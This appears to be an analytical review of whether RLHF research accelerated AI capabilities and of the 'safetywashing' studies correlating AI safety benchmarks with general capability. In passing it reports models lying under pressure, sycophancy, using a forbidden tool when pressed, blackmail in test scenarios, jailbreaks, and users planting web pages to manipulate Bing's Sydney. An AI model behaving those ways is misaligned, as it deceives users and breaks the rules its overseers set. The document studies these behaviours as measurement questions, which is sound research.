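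Others blamed poor training. One commenter noted that Sydney repeated itself in ways that text-davinci-002 and Google's LaMDA chatbot did not, although neither was trained with RLHF. Sydney could also search the web, and some users planted pages for it to find, which made it easier to manipulate. Habryka accepted that bad data was a plausible explanation but doubted it was the right one. Sydney is poor evidence for either side while the argument rests on a guess about how Microsoft trained it.

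The other explanation for ChatGPT's success is that it was free and easy to use. Two of the OpenAI researchers who built it partly support this in MIT Technology Review's *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (2023). Liam Fedus says the team started from the same language model as InstructGPT and trained it in a similar way, but added conversational data, which helped a lot. John Schulman says the two models' capabilities did not differ much on standard benchmarks, but ChatGPT was more accessible and usable.

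Developers had been able to use InstructGPT models, which were trained with RLHF, for months before ChatGPT, so RLHF alone was not enough to produce a boom. That doesn't show that ChatGPT would have been as popular without it. A better test would train the same underlying model in two ways, one with reinforcement learning and one with the best available imitation training, give the two versions to similar groups of users through the same chat interface, and compare how many kept using them. OpenAI could have run such a test, but it would have measured only what users did, not how investors or Google reacted.

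### Would someone else have done it?

Habryka's strongest evidence against rediscovery is that no other capabilities-focused lab had built its own RLHF system before ChatGPT, apart from Anthropic, which he excluded because many of its staff came from OpenAI. He put the gap between GPT-3 and ChatGPT at a year and a half, but it was about two and a half years, which makes the apparent lack of competition more striking.

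DeepMind is a counterexample, though not an independent one. In September 2022 it described Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF, but by then it employed Irving, who had helped develop the method at another lab. Sparrow is therefore weak evidence about the independent-discovery lag. Every lab could also read the 2017 paper, and once researchers publish a result, nobody can observe how long the rest of the field would have taken to find it.

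Christiano's main candidate for developing RLHF independently was Schulman, who led the reinforcement learning team that developed ChatGPT, according to Manke of UC Berkeley. Christiano thought Schulman would have turned to language models after GPT-3 anyway and used RLHF or something equally good. Habryka was unconvinced because Schulman cared about safety himself and worked at the same company as Christiano. Habryka wanted examples of RLHF teams with no connection to Christiano.

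There is stronger evidence that someone else would soon have developed a substitute for RLHF than that someone else would soon have developed RLHF itself. At about the same time as InstructGPT, several groups developed ways of training language models on instructions, mostly by having them imitate example responses. Without any one of these groups, instruction training would probably have been delayed only briefly. If imitation alone was good enough for a successful chatbot, the absence of RLHF would have delayed ChatGPT very little, even if nobody else had invented RLHF for years.

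The two men had also disagreed before ChatGPT came out. Habryka recalled Christiano arguing that if RLHF removed an important obstacle to selling AI, more people interested in capabilities would already be working on it. Habryka took ChatGPT as evidence against this argument, though he warned that he might be misremembering it. Christiano answered that his team did the work before it mattered commercially and that others would have done it once it did. Both could be true, since companies can overlook a valuable method for several years and then copy it within months of seeing it succeed.

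Replaceability reduces the benefits of safety research as well as its harms. One critic argued that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's work could not have helped safety. Christiano replied that most science mainly makes things happen earlier, and that having RLHF sooner let researchers start sooner on the problems it leaves unsolved. This is a fair reply, but it means a funder who assumes others would soon have developed RLHF when estimating the harm cannot then credit the researchers with the full benefit.

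### Dividing the credit

Transformers, better chips, OpenAI's existence, GPT-3 and Google's decisions all influenced AI investment. Christiano suspected that Habryka's way of assigning effects would give each such influence so large a share of the credit that the shares would add up to far more than the total.

The counterfactual effects of several factors can legitimately add up to more than the total when the factors are needed together. Suppose ChatGPT attracts $10 billion only if it has a strong underlying model, a convenient interface and RLHF. Removing any one of them loses the whole $10 billion, so the three counterfactual effects add up to $30 billion. The Shapley value is a common way to divide the money. It averages the amount each factor adds across every order in which the factors could arrive, which here gives each about $3.3 billion.

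Now suppose that imitation training, which was also available, would have worked as well as RLHF. The counterfactual effect of RLHF is then zero, but it still gets a twelfth of the credit under the Shapley value, or about $0.8 billion. A funder who wants to know what would have happened without the research should use the counterfactual effect, while someone dividing responsibility for what did happen might prefer the Shapley value. Both measures depend heavily on what substitutes were available and how well they would have worked.

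Habryka tried to show that $10 billion was reasonable by estimating how much AI investment varies. He thought it varied by about 50% from year to year and that successful products explained half of this variation. That left $50–125 billion for products to explain, of which ChatGPT would need 8–20%. Christiano pointed out in Habryka's defence that the variances of independent effects (the squares of their standard deviations) add, rather than the standard deviations themselves. A hundred independent causes that each shift investment up or down by $10 billion would therefore produce a combined standard deviation of √(100 × 10²) = $100 billion. So the $10 billion is not absurd, but the argument isn't evidence that ChatGPT had an effect of that size.

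### Whether the money counts

If spillover means only that a method makes models better at their tasks, the small difference between text-davinci-002 and 003 suggests that RLHF's effect was small. Habryka's much larger figure depends on counting the investment that ChatGPT attracted. Gains from investment also count as spillover, but some of this investment might have come later anyway.

Christiano thought ChatGPT was so influential because people had not noticed how good language models had become. They would have noticed by the release of GPT-4 at the latest. He therefore thought it made more sense to ask how much investment ChatGPT brought forward, and by how long.

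His suggestion changes the estimate a lot. Suppose ChatGPT raised investment by $10 billion a year, and GPT-4 would have done the same when it came out three and a half months later. ChatGPT would then have added only about $2.9 billion, or 0.6–1.5% of a year's investment if we use Habryka's total. Under the proportional rule, that is a speedup of two to five days. Habryka could answer that GPT-4 might not have had the same effect without a chat product, or without a race already under way.

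Christiano also believed that faster investment growth later would cancel most of the benefit of having avoided RLHF. If people underestimate AI for longer, investment would start from a lower level but may grow faster once they realise their mistake. His conclusion depends on whether the later growth catches up. If chip factories and power stations take years to build, investors may not be able to make up for lost time by spending more.

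He saw a stronger case for harm in some safety researchers' help with training large language models than in their work on RLHF. That help would count loosely as spillover from the safety community, but attributing it to safety research would be misleading if it was not meant to improve safety.

### What the historical record can establish

The record can reliably show when one group used another's work. The path from the 2017 paper to ChatGPT runs through named teams at the same company, so there is little doubt that RLHF contributed. The record can also rule out a claimed spillover. For example, the Google researchers who introduced Transformers were working on ordinary language processing, and Alec Radford's early work at OpenAI on pre-training language models had nothing to do with alignment.

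Interpretability research, which studies how networks work internally, is another case where later designers credit earlier work. Researchers at Anthropic described induction heads, parts of a Transformer that find an earlier occurrence of a pattern and copy what came next. Albert Gu and Tri Dao cited this work in 2023 when they introduced Mamba, an alternative to the Transformer that processes long texts with less computation. They used an induction task as one of two small problems to explain what earlier models of its kind lacked, then showed that Mamba could solve it.

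Gu and Dao's citation shows that interpretability research was useful to them, but not that Mamba would have come later without it. In their other problem, a network had to copy some items from a sequence and ignore the rest. This also tests whether a network can remember selectively, and it came from ordinary research on sequence models. An experiment that removed Mamba's selection mechanism could show how much the mechanism helps, but not whether Gu and Dao would have thought of it without the work on induction heads.

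Citation counts can also understate the spillover, because a researcher may pick up an idea in conversation or a company may use a published method without saying so. Treating every citation as a necessary step would overstate the spillover.

### Later reassessments

The physicist Michael Nielsen is closer to Habryka's position. In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023), he calls practical alignment work "extremely accelerationist" and thinks Christiano only partly faced up to how much his research would hasten dangerous systems. He compares ChatGPT with Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users could easily provoke into saying terrible things. If ChatGPT had behaved like that, he argues, newspapers would still be giving AI only minor mentions.

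This argument is plausible for alignment techniques as a whole. It applies less to RLHF, because OpenAI could have avoided another Tay without it. Imitation training had already produced better-behaved models, and the underlying models had improved a great deal since Tay.

In a June 2025 postscript to *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) repeats the charge. He writes that RLHF was crucial to ChatGPT's launch, and that the launch helped start a race towards superintelligence. He expects later alignment techniques to have the same effect by keeping more powerful systems acceptable to customers and governments. He does not estimate how many days or months RLHF saved.

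Schulman has since suggested that, with full hindsight, a few people could probably have reached the level of GPT-3.5 in 2018 or 2019 (quoted in TeamDay's *John Schulman*). If so, the field lacked mainly knowledge, and the discoveries that supplied it together accounted for several years of progress. It is still hard to say how much of that was due to RLHF, because Schulman's hypothetical team would have known about every other discovery too.

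Christiano's estimate of a few days is believable for his own contribution. For RLHF as a whole, a few days to several weeks seems defensible. The higher figures hold only if imitation training would have been a poor substitute and the investment that followed ChatGPT would not have come soon anyway. OpenAI's private records might settle the first point, but the second depends on what Google, Microsoft and their investors would have done without ChatGPT.

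## Correlating safety benchmarks with general capability: the safetywashing analysis

Any estimate of how much RLHF sped up AI depends on guesses about what investors and rival companies would otherwise have done. Researchers can calculate the correlation between safety and capability using only benchmark scores, which they can collect for any model they can run. If the models that score best on a safety benchmark are nearly always the most capable ones, a developer can probably raise its safety score just by building a more capable model.

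Safetywashing means presenting such a gain in capability as progress on safety. Scholl (2022), in *Safetywashing*, modelled the word on greenwashing, in which companies make themselves look kinder to the environment than they are. His example was a start-up that planned to train language models to use all the world's software interfaces and described this as the safest route to general intelligence. One commenter remembered people in AI ethics using the word in 2018.

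*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) measured how far common safety benchmarks allow capability gains to be presented as safety progress. This can happen without deliberate deception, because people tend to treat anything a safety team publishes as safety research, companies want to look responsible, and researchers want grants. The paper follows up Hendrycks and Mazeika's advice to measure capability alongside safety, and both are among its authors.

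### From benchmark scores to a correlation

The calculation starts with a matrix of scores, with one row per model and one column per capability benchmark. Ren and colleagues standardise each column by subtracting the benchmark's average score and dividing by its standard deviation, so that a benchmark whose scores vary by 40 points doesn't count more than one whose scores vary by 5.

They combine each model's results into a single capability score using principal component analysis. The score is a weighted sum of the standardised results:

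capability score of model *i* = *w*₁*B*ᵢ₁ + *w*₂*B*ᵢ₂ + … + *w*ₖ*B*ᵢₖ

Here *B*ᵢ₁ is model *i*'s standardised result on the first benchmark, *w*₁ is that benchmark's weight, and *k* is the number of benchmarks. The analysis uses the first principal component, which is the set of weights that spreads the models' scores as widely as possible when the squares of the weights must add up to 1. Without that constraint, larger weights alone would increase the spread.

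Suppose there are only two benchmarks, whose results have a correlation of 0.8. The two weights are then equal, and the component captures (1 + 0.8)/2 = 90% of the variation. If the benchmarks were uncorrelated, one component could capture only 50%. A single capability score is therefore a good summary only when models that do well on one test tend to do well on the others.

A plain average would probably lead to similar conclusions, according to a co-author's comment on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a forum post that summarises the paper. The co-author preferred the principal component because it gives more weight to benchmarks that better separate strong models from weak ones.

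The last step compares the capability scores with the same models' results on a safety benchmark. Ren and colleagues reverse the safety scores where necessary, so that a higher score always means a safer model. They then calculate Spearman's rank correlation, which ignores the scores themselves and compares only the order of the models. It is 1 if the two orders are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. When no models are tied, the formula is:

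ρ = 1 − 6 × Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

where *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 for capability and 1, 3, 2, 4 and 5 for safety. The second and third models swap places, so *d*² is 1 for each of them and 0 for the rest. The sum is 2, and ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. Ren and colleagues would report this as a capabilities correlation of 90%.

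### Which models and capability benchmarks

The main analysis covers 26 chat models, which developers have fine-tuned to hold conversations or follow instructions, and 27 base models, which have not had this extra training. They range from a version of Qwen-1.5 with half a billion parameters to Llama 3 70B, Mixtral 8x22B and Falcon 180B. All date from 2024 or earlier, and anyone can download them. Ren and colleagues mostly left out closed models for technical reasons, such as the difficulty of calculating the probabilities these models assign to answers. GPT-4o, which they added in a separate comparison, was clearly ahead of the other models.

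The safetywashing analysis uses twelve capability benchmarks covering mathematics, medicine, logic, common sense and general knowledge. The first principal component of the scores explains 70.8% of the variation among chat models and 78.3% among base models. The chat figure mostly reflects the average correlation between the benchmarks, which is 67.5%. If every pair of benchmarks correlated at exactly that level, the first component would explain (1 + 11 × 0.675)/12 = 70.2% of the variation.

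Newer models show a similar pattern. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, took scores from a public leaderboard in July 2026 and found that the first component explained 79.4% of the variation across twelve benchmarks. The sample had 96 configurations, some of which were the same model at different effort settings. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) attributes 75% of the variation across 156 models and ten benchmarks to one factor, but its data come from the same leaderboard operator.

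A single capability score still misses some differences between models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* cites an analysis that found a second component, nicknamed "Claudiness", for models that are strong at coding but weak at vision and mathematics, a common profile among Anthropic's Claude models. The newer studies support summarising capability in one score, but they don't show whether each safety benchmark still has the same correlation with capability as in 2024.

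Ren and colleagues also correlated each safety benchmark with training compute. They obtained or estimated compute for 21 of the 26 chat models, multiplying the number of parameters by the number of training tokens (pieces of text) and then by 6. A model with 7 billion parameters trained on 2 trillion tokens would have used about 8.4 × 10²² operations. This second correlation helps check whether the results depend on the choice of twelve capability benchmarks. The check is not very independent, though, because compute and the capability score have a correlation of 96.5% among base models.

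### What counts as high

Ren and colleagues treat a correlation below 40% as low. As reference points for higher values, they give the 67.5% average correlation among their capability benchmarks and the 81.5% correlation between maths scores on the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams. They argue that if a safety benchmark correlates with capability about as strongly as these tests do with each other, it measures little besides capability.

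The 67.5% figure is a slightly misleading standard because it compares pairs of individual tests, whereas a capabilities correlation compares one test with a combination of twelve. Combining tests averages out some of their peculiarities, which tends to raise the correlation. Among chat models, the twelve capability benchmarks correlate 83% on average with the capability score they make up. That is probably the fairer standard, although it is inflated a little because each benchmark contributes to the score.

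By this standard, 80% is typical of a capability test and 67.5% is rather low for one. But a lower correlation doesn't prove that a benchmark measures something other than capability. MATH, a set of competition problems that is clearly a capability benchmark, has a correlation of only 61.5%.

The 40% cut-off is a convention, and a sample of 26 models can't support a precise boundary. Even if the models were independent, a measured correlation of 40% would be compatible with a true value from about zero to nearly 70%. Many of the models come from the same families, so the real uncertainty is larger. A result of 80% or 90% is much harder to attribute to chance than the difference between 35% and 45%.

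### Results by area

About half of the safety benchmarks correlate highly with capability. The table gives the main results for chat models. A negative figure means more capable models tend to score as less safe.

| Area | Benchmark | Correlation with capability | Correlation with compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human preferences | MT-Bench | 78.7% | 79.8% |
| Human preferences | Chatbot Arena | 62.1% | 61.5% |
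| Ethical knowledge | ETHICS | 82.2% | 81.6% |
| Ethical behaviour | MACHIAVELLI | −49.9% | −31.6% |
| Ethical behaviour | Sycophancy | −66.8% | −66.8% |
| Bias | BBQ, ambiguous questions | −37.3% | −17.5% |
| Bias | CrowS-Pairs | 28.5% | 2.8% |
| Bias | Discrim-Eval | 33.2% | 34.2% |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, multiple choice | 81.2% | 83.1% |
| Scalable oversight | GPQA | 77.7% | 77.2% |
| Scalable oversight | QuALITY | 88.8% | 91.6% |
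| Older robustness tests | ANLI | 81.5% | 86.1% |
| Older robustness tests | AdvGLUE | 65.5% | 69.2% |
| Jailbreaks | Written by people | −31.4% | −15.2% |
| Jailbreaks | TAP, written by a language model | −42.8% | −22.5% |
| Jailbreaks | GCG, computed suffixes | −28.4% | −9.2% |
| Weapons-related knowledge | WMDP, biology | −87.5% | −91.1% |
| Weapons-related knowledge | WMDP, chemistry | −81.1% | −83.0% |
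| Weapons-related knowledge | WMDP, cybersecurity | −86.0% | −85.7% |

The human preference benchmarks are close to what RLHF trains for. In Chatbot Arena, people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. In MT-Bench, language models judge 80 multi-turn conversations. Hendrycks and Mazeika pointed out that users prefer smarter models. Researchers who rely on these benchmarks to measure alignment would therefore count much ordinary capability progress as alignment progress.

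Scalable oversight is research on supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. GPQA contains graduate-level science questions, and QuALITY tests understanding of long passages. Researchers have used both in oversight experiments, but a model's own accuracy on them measures capability. An oversight experiment could still use the same questions to study, for example, whether a less knowledgeable judge can recognise the right answer with an AI system's help.

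The ethics results differ because the benchmarks test different things. ETHICS tests whether a model recognises moral considerations in everyday situations, which requires knowledge and comprehension. MACHIAVELLI measures harmful or power-seeking behaviour in text-based adventure games, and the sycophancy test measures how often a model gives the answer its user seems to want. Ren and colleagues suggest that tests of ethical knowledge are more likely to track capability than tests of behaviour, but warn against relying on this distinction without measuring the correlation.

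Two parts of one benchmark can also correlate very differently with general capability. BBQ's ambiguous questions don't contain enough information to determine the answer, so a model that falls back on a stereotype shows bias. Another set of BBQ questions supplies the missing information, so it mainly tests reading comprehension. That set has a correlation of 76.8%, compared with −37.3% for the ambiguous questions. BBQ's designers presented it as a point of comparison, but Google DeepMind reported results on it as a safety measure for its Gemma models.

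Ren and colleagues give plausible arguments for and against treating adversarial robustness, the ability to withstand inputs designed to cause mistakes, as a general capability. They argue that unreliability has kept self-driving cars from wide use, but also that protecting a program from malicious inputs doesn't generally make it faster or more useful. Their measurements support the first argument for some benchmarks and the second for others.

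ANLI and AdvGLUE are fixed collections of questions that researchers chose or altered to fool earlier language models. Newer models can do better on them just by understanding language better. On the tasks AdvGLUE draws on, scores on the unaltered questions had a 61.7% correlation with general capability. Adding typos, paraphrases and other distractions raised the correlation to 65.5%, so the alterations did not separate robustness from capability.

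Jailbreaks are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, and resistance to them did not improve with capability. For jailbreaks written by people, the correlation between resistance and capability was −31.4% among chat models and −79.2% among base models. The base models had probably not learned to refuse harmful requests, so the more capable ones gave more competent harmful answers. Safety training would weaken that link in the chat models.

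In vision, accuracy on naturally confusing photographs had a correlation of 97.9% with ordinary image-recognition accuracy, while resistance to small, deliberately computed pixel changes had a correlation of −41.8%. However, the second figure comes from a different set of models, many of them versions of one network trained to resist attacks of different strengths. Such training often reduces ordinary accuracy, so the choice of models may explain part of the difference.

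WMDP tests knowledge that could help someone build weapons or carry out cyberattacks, and Ren and colleagues reverse its score so that knowing less counts as safer. The reversed score has a strong negative correlation with general capability, nearly as strong as QuALITY's positive one, because dangerous knowledge tends to increase along with other knowledge. Ren and colleagues conclude that WMDP is a poor tool for safetywashing, since making a model generally more capable lowers its score. But a developer could raise the score by making the model worse at everything, so a method that raises it needs a separate test for lost capability.

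### The same test can give different answers

The way researchers score a benchmark can affect its correlation with general capability as much as its subject does. TruthfulQA contains 817 questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. When chat models wrote their own answers and another model judged only whether they were true, the correlation was 32.8%. Under this rule, "I have no comment" counts as true. The correlation rose to 72.9% when the score also required answers to be informative.

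*Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026), which tests AI agents that operate phones, reports a similar difference. Across the same eight models, the ordinary correlation with general capability was 0.906 for one safety metric and 0.239 for another.

Calibration is the clearest case because the difference has a mathematical explanation. Researchers often measure calibration with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcomes. Root mean square (RMS) calibration error compares a model's confidence with how often it is right at that confidence level. Lower values are better for both measures, so Ren and colleagues reversed them. They then compared the results with accuracy on the same questions rather than the capability score.

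Among chat models tested on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while RMS calibration error had a 20.1% correlation. For image recognition, the correlations were 98.5% and 15.2%, respectively.

The Brier score has two parts. Let *c* be the model's confidence in its chosen answer and *p*(*c*) the share of its answers at that confidence that are right. If we score only whether the chosen answer is right, then:

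Brier score = average of (*p*(*c*) − *c*)² + average of *p*(*c*)(1 − *p*(*c*))

The first term is the squared RMS calibration error. The second is the refinement term, which is small when *p*(*c*) is close to 0 or 1. For a model that has the same confidence in every answer and is right more than half the time, greater accuracy reduces this term even if calibration doesn't improve.

An invented comparison shows how much this can matter. Each model below has the same confidence in all its answers.

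| Model | Confidence | Accuracy | Calibration term | Refinement term | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well calibrated | 70% | 70% | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Overconfident | 99% | 90% | 0.008 | 0.09 | 0.098 |

The overconfident model gets the better Brier score because it is more accurate. RMS calibration error reverses the order, with 0 for the first model and 0.09 for the overconfident one. The Brier score can be useful for comparing calibration methods applied to a single model, where accuracy may hardly change, but it is misleading for comparing models that differ a lot in accuracy.

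The separation is less complete on other tests. Among chat models, the correlation between RMS calibration error and accuracy was 38.6% on medical questions and 47.9% on questions about physical common sense. The second figure is above the 40% cut-off, but both are well below the Brier score's 83.4% and 99.2% on the same tests.

### Correlation and slope

Correlation measures how consistently safety scores rise with capability. The slope measures how much they rise. Ren and colleagues consider a benchmark most open to safetywashing when both are high, although they mostly report correlations. For the ordinary correlation coefficient, which uses scores instead of ranks, the two are related by:

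slope = correlation × (standard deviation of safety scores / standard deviation of capability scores)

Suppose two safety benchmarks each have a Pearson correlation of 0.8 with capability, but the standard deviation of scores across models is 20 points on the first and 2 points on the second. A one-standard-deviation increase in capability then predicts a gain of 16 points on the first benchmark and 1.6 points on the second. If a safety method adds 5 points, its effect could easily be hard to distinguish from capability gains on the first benchmark but would be clear on the second.

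A rank correlation can be 100% even if the most capable model scores only a fraction of a point more than the weakest. MACHIAVELLI scores, for example, varied little across the chat models. The benchmark's correlation of −49.9% means that more capable models tended to rank lower, but not necessarily that they behaved much worse.

A commenter on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* pointed out that, once the correlation is known, the slope adds information only about the spread of the scores. He suggested reporting that spread directly, or using the slope alone. A co-author agreed that the spread across models expressed the idea more naturally, but noted that it can be small for reasons unrelated to a benchmark's quality. Reporting the correlation, slope and spread would take little work once the scores are available.

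### Reporting the correlation

Ren and colleagues recommend reporting the capabilities correlation of every new safety benchmark. They also want designers to look for safety properties that don't simply improve with capability, and developers to stop using highly correlated benchmarks as evidence of safety progress. Their advice applies to benchmarks that researchers try to improve on, not to diagnostic tests, which check whether a model has reached some level of capability.

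Researchers could instead keep the existing benchmarks and agree to compare safety methods only on the same underlying model. Ren and colleagues doubt that such norms last once a benchmark becomes popular. For example, early research on recognising corrupted images used metrics that adjusted for general accuracy, but later work moved towards metrics more closely correlated with capability. Using RMS calibration error instead of the Brier score builds much of the adjustment into the metric.

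Ren and colleagues also use the correlations to suggest which problems safety researchers should work on. They draw on the computer scientist Rich Sutton's "Bitter Lesson", the observation that methods that can use growing computing power tend to replace those designed for a fixed amount. If a safety property improves as models get larger, capability researchers will probably deliver it anyway, so safety researchers can concentrate on problems likely to persist in later models.

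Successful safety research can make a safety benchmark more correlated with capability. Suppose someone finds a training method that makes robustness improve with capability, and every developer adopts it. The robustness benchmark will then become more correlated with capability because safety researchers solved part of the problem. Ren and colleagues welcome this outcome and recommend rechecking correlations as training methods change. The correlation has already changed once for TruthfulQA. Larger models did worse on it at first because they repeated more misconceptions, but even larger models later did better. The forum post predicts the same reversal for sycophancy.

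Some later work has made comparisons of this kind, including *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026), an audit of benchmarks for AI agents. The recommendation has also influenced benchmark design. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) aims to separate honesty from accuracy, which TruthfulQA combines. It first gives a model a reason to state something false, then asks about the same fact in neutral terms to find out what the model believes. It counts a statement that contradicts the model's belief as a lie, even if the belief is wrong.

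Across 27 models, training compute had a rank correlation of 87.3% with accuracy on MASK and −59.9% with honesty. Models trained with more compute thus tended to be more accurate, but not more honest under pressure. The honesty correlation may exaggerate the decline, because MASK doesn't count evasive answers or the absence of a consistent belief as lies. A weak model could score as honest partly because it lacks the knowledge to form a consistent belief that its answers could contradict.

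## What benchmark correlation can and cannot say about spillover

A capabilities correlation shows whether more capable models score better on a safety benchmark. It does not measure spillover, which is the capability that models gain because of safety research. A benchmark can therefore have a correlation of 90% with general capability even if no safety method that researchers try on it makes a model more capable. The correlation can also be near zero when a method that raises scores on the benchmark makes models much more capable in other ways.

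### Which way the effect runs

In the earlier example of five models, here called A to E, the capability and safety rankings differ only because B and C swap places, so the rank correlation is 0.9. If a new safety method makes E, the weakest model, the safest of the five without making it more capable, the other four each fall one place for safety. The squared rank differences then add up to 22, and the correlation drops to 1 − 6 × 22/120 = −0.1. The method has no spillover, so it would have been wrong to read the original 0.9 as a forecast of high spillover.

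If the method instead makes E both the most capable and the safest model, the others fall one place on both lists. B and C are again the only models whose two ranks differ, so the correlation returns to 0.9.

| Model | Capability before | Safety before | Safety after | Capability after, if the method has a large spillover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
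| D | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| E | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 |

So the method with a large spillover does not change the correlation, even though the method with no spillover changes it completely. A method that made all five models equally more capable would not change the correlation either, because every model would keep its rank.

Two equations make the difference clearer:

safety score = *a* + *b* × capability + *c* × method

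capability = *k* + *d* × method

Here "method" is 1 for a model built with the safety method and 0 for any other model. Spillover is *d*, the capability that the method adds. The method's direct effect on safety is *c*, and *b* is the rise in the safety score per extra point of capability. A correlation across models depends mostly on *b* and on how widely the models' capabilities vary. It provides no information about *d* unless some of the models were built with the method and otherwise similar models were not.

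A negative correlation has the same limit. Ren and colleagues found that more capable models know more about biological weapons, but this correlation doesn't show whether removing that knowledge would damage a model's other abilities.

Even *b* is hard to interpret causally. A rich developer can afford both a larger model and a larger safety team, which would produce a correlation even if neither affected the other. Wang and colleagues looked for such differences between developers in a sample of 41 models from 12 developers, using two safety tests. One measured how rarely a model blackmailed someone or leaked information in fictional scenarios, and the other measured resistance to jailbreaks. Within the six developers with at least four models, the correlation between capability and safety averaged −0.14 on the first test and 0.26 on the second.

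After adjusting for capability, differences between developers accounted for about 34% of the variation in safety ranks on the first test and 57% on the second. Some of this would arise by chance with so few models per developer. But models with similar academic test scores can differ a lot in safety, and their developers' training choices are one likely reason.

### A few models more or less

A single published figure also makes the correlation look more stable than it is. In their main analysis, Wang and colleagues ran four safety benchmarks for agents (models that can act, for instance by using software tools) on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. One of the benchmarks, R-Judge, contains 571 records of what agents did, each of which the model under test must label as safe or unsafe. Specificity is the share of harmless records that the model labels as safe.

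Across the first nine models, specificity had a rank correlation of 0.85 with MMLU, a test of academic knowledge. Across 20 models, the correlation was 0.16, and it stayed between 0.04 and 0.32 when the team recalculated it leaving out each developer's models in turn. Someone who had stopped at nine models would have concluded that specificity measured little more than capability. A rough calculation that treats the models as independent gives a 95% interval of about 0.4 to 0.97 for the nine-model correlation and −0.3 to 0.6 for the 20-model correlation, so even the latter is imprecise.

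Other relationships in the audit also changed as the sample grew.

| Relationship | Smaller sample | Larger sample |
|---|---|---|
| R-Judge specificity and MMLU | 0.85 (9 models) | 0.16 (20 models) |
| R-Judge specificity and AgentHarm safety | −0.64 (7 models) | 0.02 (18 models) |
| Capability and avoiding blackmail or leaks | −0.44 (21 models) | −0.16 (40 models) |
| Capability and resistance to jailbreaks | 0.08 (21 models) | 0.34 (41 models) |

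AgentHarm tests whether an agent carries out harmful tasks. With seven models, refusing such tasks seemed to trade off against recognising harmless behaviour, but this pattern disappeared with 18 models. A quarter of random groups of seven drawn from those 18 would show a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. The changes in the last two rows are less certain. For blackmail and leaks, the 95% interval for the change runs from −0.25 to 0.78, so the samples may differ only by chance.

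The correlation depends as much on the choice of metric as on the choice of models. For the same R-Judge answers, the correlation with MMLU was 0.16 for specificity, 0.71 for balanced accuracy (the average of the success rates on harmless and unsafe records) and 0.76 for F1, the benchmark's headline score. The correlations with GPQA, the set of graduate-level science questions, were 0.07, 0.49 and 0.62. A developer could therefore use the same answers to present R-Judge as either almost independent of capability or closely tied to it.

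Neither extreme is a good measure of safety judgement. F1 combines precision, the share of "unsafe" labels that are right, with recall, the share of unsafe records that the model catches. If a fraction π of the records are unsafe, a model that labels everything unsafe has a precision of π and a recall of 1, which gives:

F1 = 2π / (1 + π)

In R-Judge, 52.7% of the records are unsafe, so a model that labels every record unsafe gets an F1 score of 0.69. Five of the 21 models with usable results scored lower, although all five could tell safe from unsafe records to some extent. Specificity has the opposite weakness, since a model that labels every record safe gets a perfect score. Its correlation with capability may be low partly because it depends on how readily a model labels records unsafe. Mistral Nemo, which had the lowest GPQA score of the 18 models that completed three of the benchmarks,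 had a specificity of 0.80, compared with 0.61 for the much more capable GPT-4.1. A low correlation with capability therefore does not prove that a benchmark measures safety.

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi et al., 2025) is designed to separate safety from capability. It gives each model a task and two tools for completing it, one safe and one that the rules forbid. The safe tool always returns an error, while a series of messages puts the model under growing pressure, such as a deadline or a shrinking budget. The score is the share of scenarios in which the model uses the forbidden tool. Scores ranged from 10.5% for OpenAI's o3 to 79.0% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The separation isn't perfect, because a model has to gather information before it can use the safe tool but can use the forbidden one immediately.

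Across 12 models, the correlation between safety on this test and the LMArena score was about 0.10. The paper is inconsistent about whether the positive sign refers to safety or to misbehaviour, but this hardly matters for a value so close to zero. The sample size matters more, because with 12 models a correlation of 0.10 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.65. LMArena is also an odd measure of capability, since Ren and colleagues counted it, under its earlier name Chatbot Arena, among the human preference benchmarks that people use to measure alignment.

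### One hundred measurements of ten models

A study can have many data points but few models. In *XL-SafetyBench*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested ten leading models for ten countries, using each country's main language. One part of the benchmark uses jailbreaks to seek harmful help tied to local circumstances, such as frauds involving the large deposits that South Korean tenants pay. The other part hides a cultural mistake in an ordinary request, such as a plan to throw away bread in Türkiye, and checks whether the model points it out. The team also gave every model 500 questions in each language from Global-MMLU, a multilingual version of MMLU.

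Across the 100 combinations of model and language, accuracy on Global-MMLU had a correlation of 0.84 with cultural sensitivity and −0.47 with the success rate of the jailbreaks. A lower success rate is safer, so both results link capability with safety. Choi and colleagues then removed the averages for each model and each language, which amounts to replacing every score with:

score − the model's average − the language's average + the overall average

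The correlations shrank to 0.23 for cultural sensitivity and −0.03 for jailbreaks. The adjusted figures measure something narrower, for example whether a model notices more Korean cultural mistakes when it does better in Korean than its other results and other models' Korean results would predict. Such a model notices only slightly more of them, and it is no harder to jailbreak in Korean. Most of the original 0.84 came from overall differences between the models and between the languages.

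This is good evidence that skill in a particular language doesn't explain a model's safety in that language, but weaker evidence against a general link between capability and safety. A capabilities correlation depends on differences between models, which the adjustment removes. The remaining differences are also small. Average accuracy ranged only from 84.4% in Korean to 89.2% in English, and one percentage point is five questions out of 500. Random error in scores that close together would pull any correlation towards zero.

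The adjustment does show that the 0.84 rests on much less evidence than 100 data points suggest, because all 100 came from the same ten models. Across those ten, models that resisted jailbreaks also tended to notice cultural mistakes, with a correlation of −0.74 between jailbreak success and cultural sensitivity. But that result depended heavily on the three models with downloadable weights. Without them, the correlation weakened to −0.27, which could easily occur by chance with seven models.

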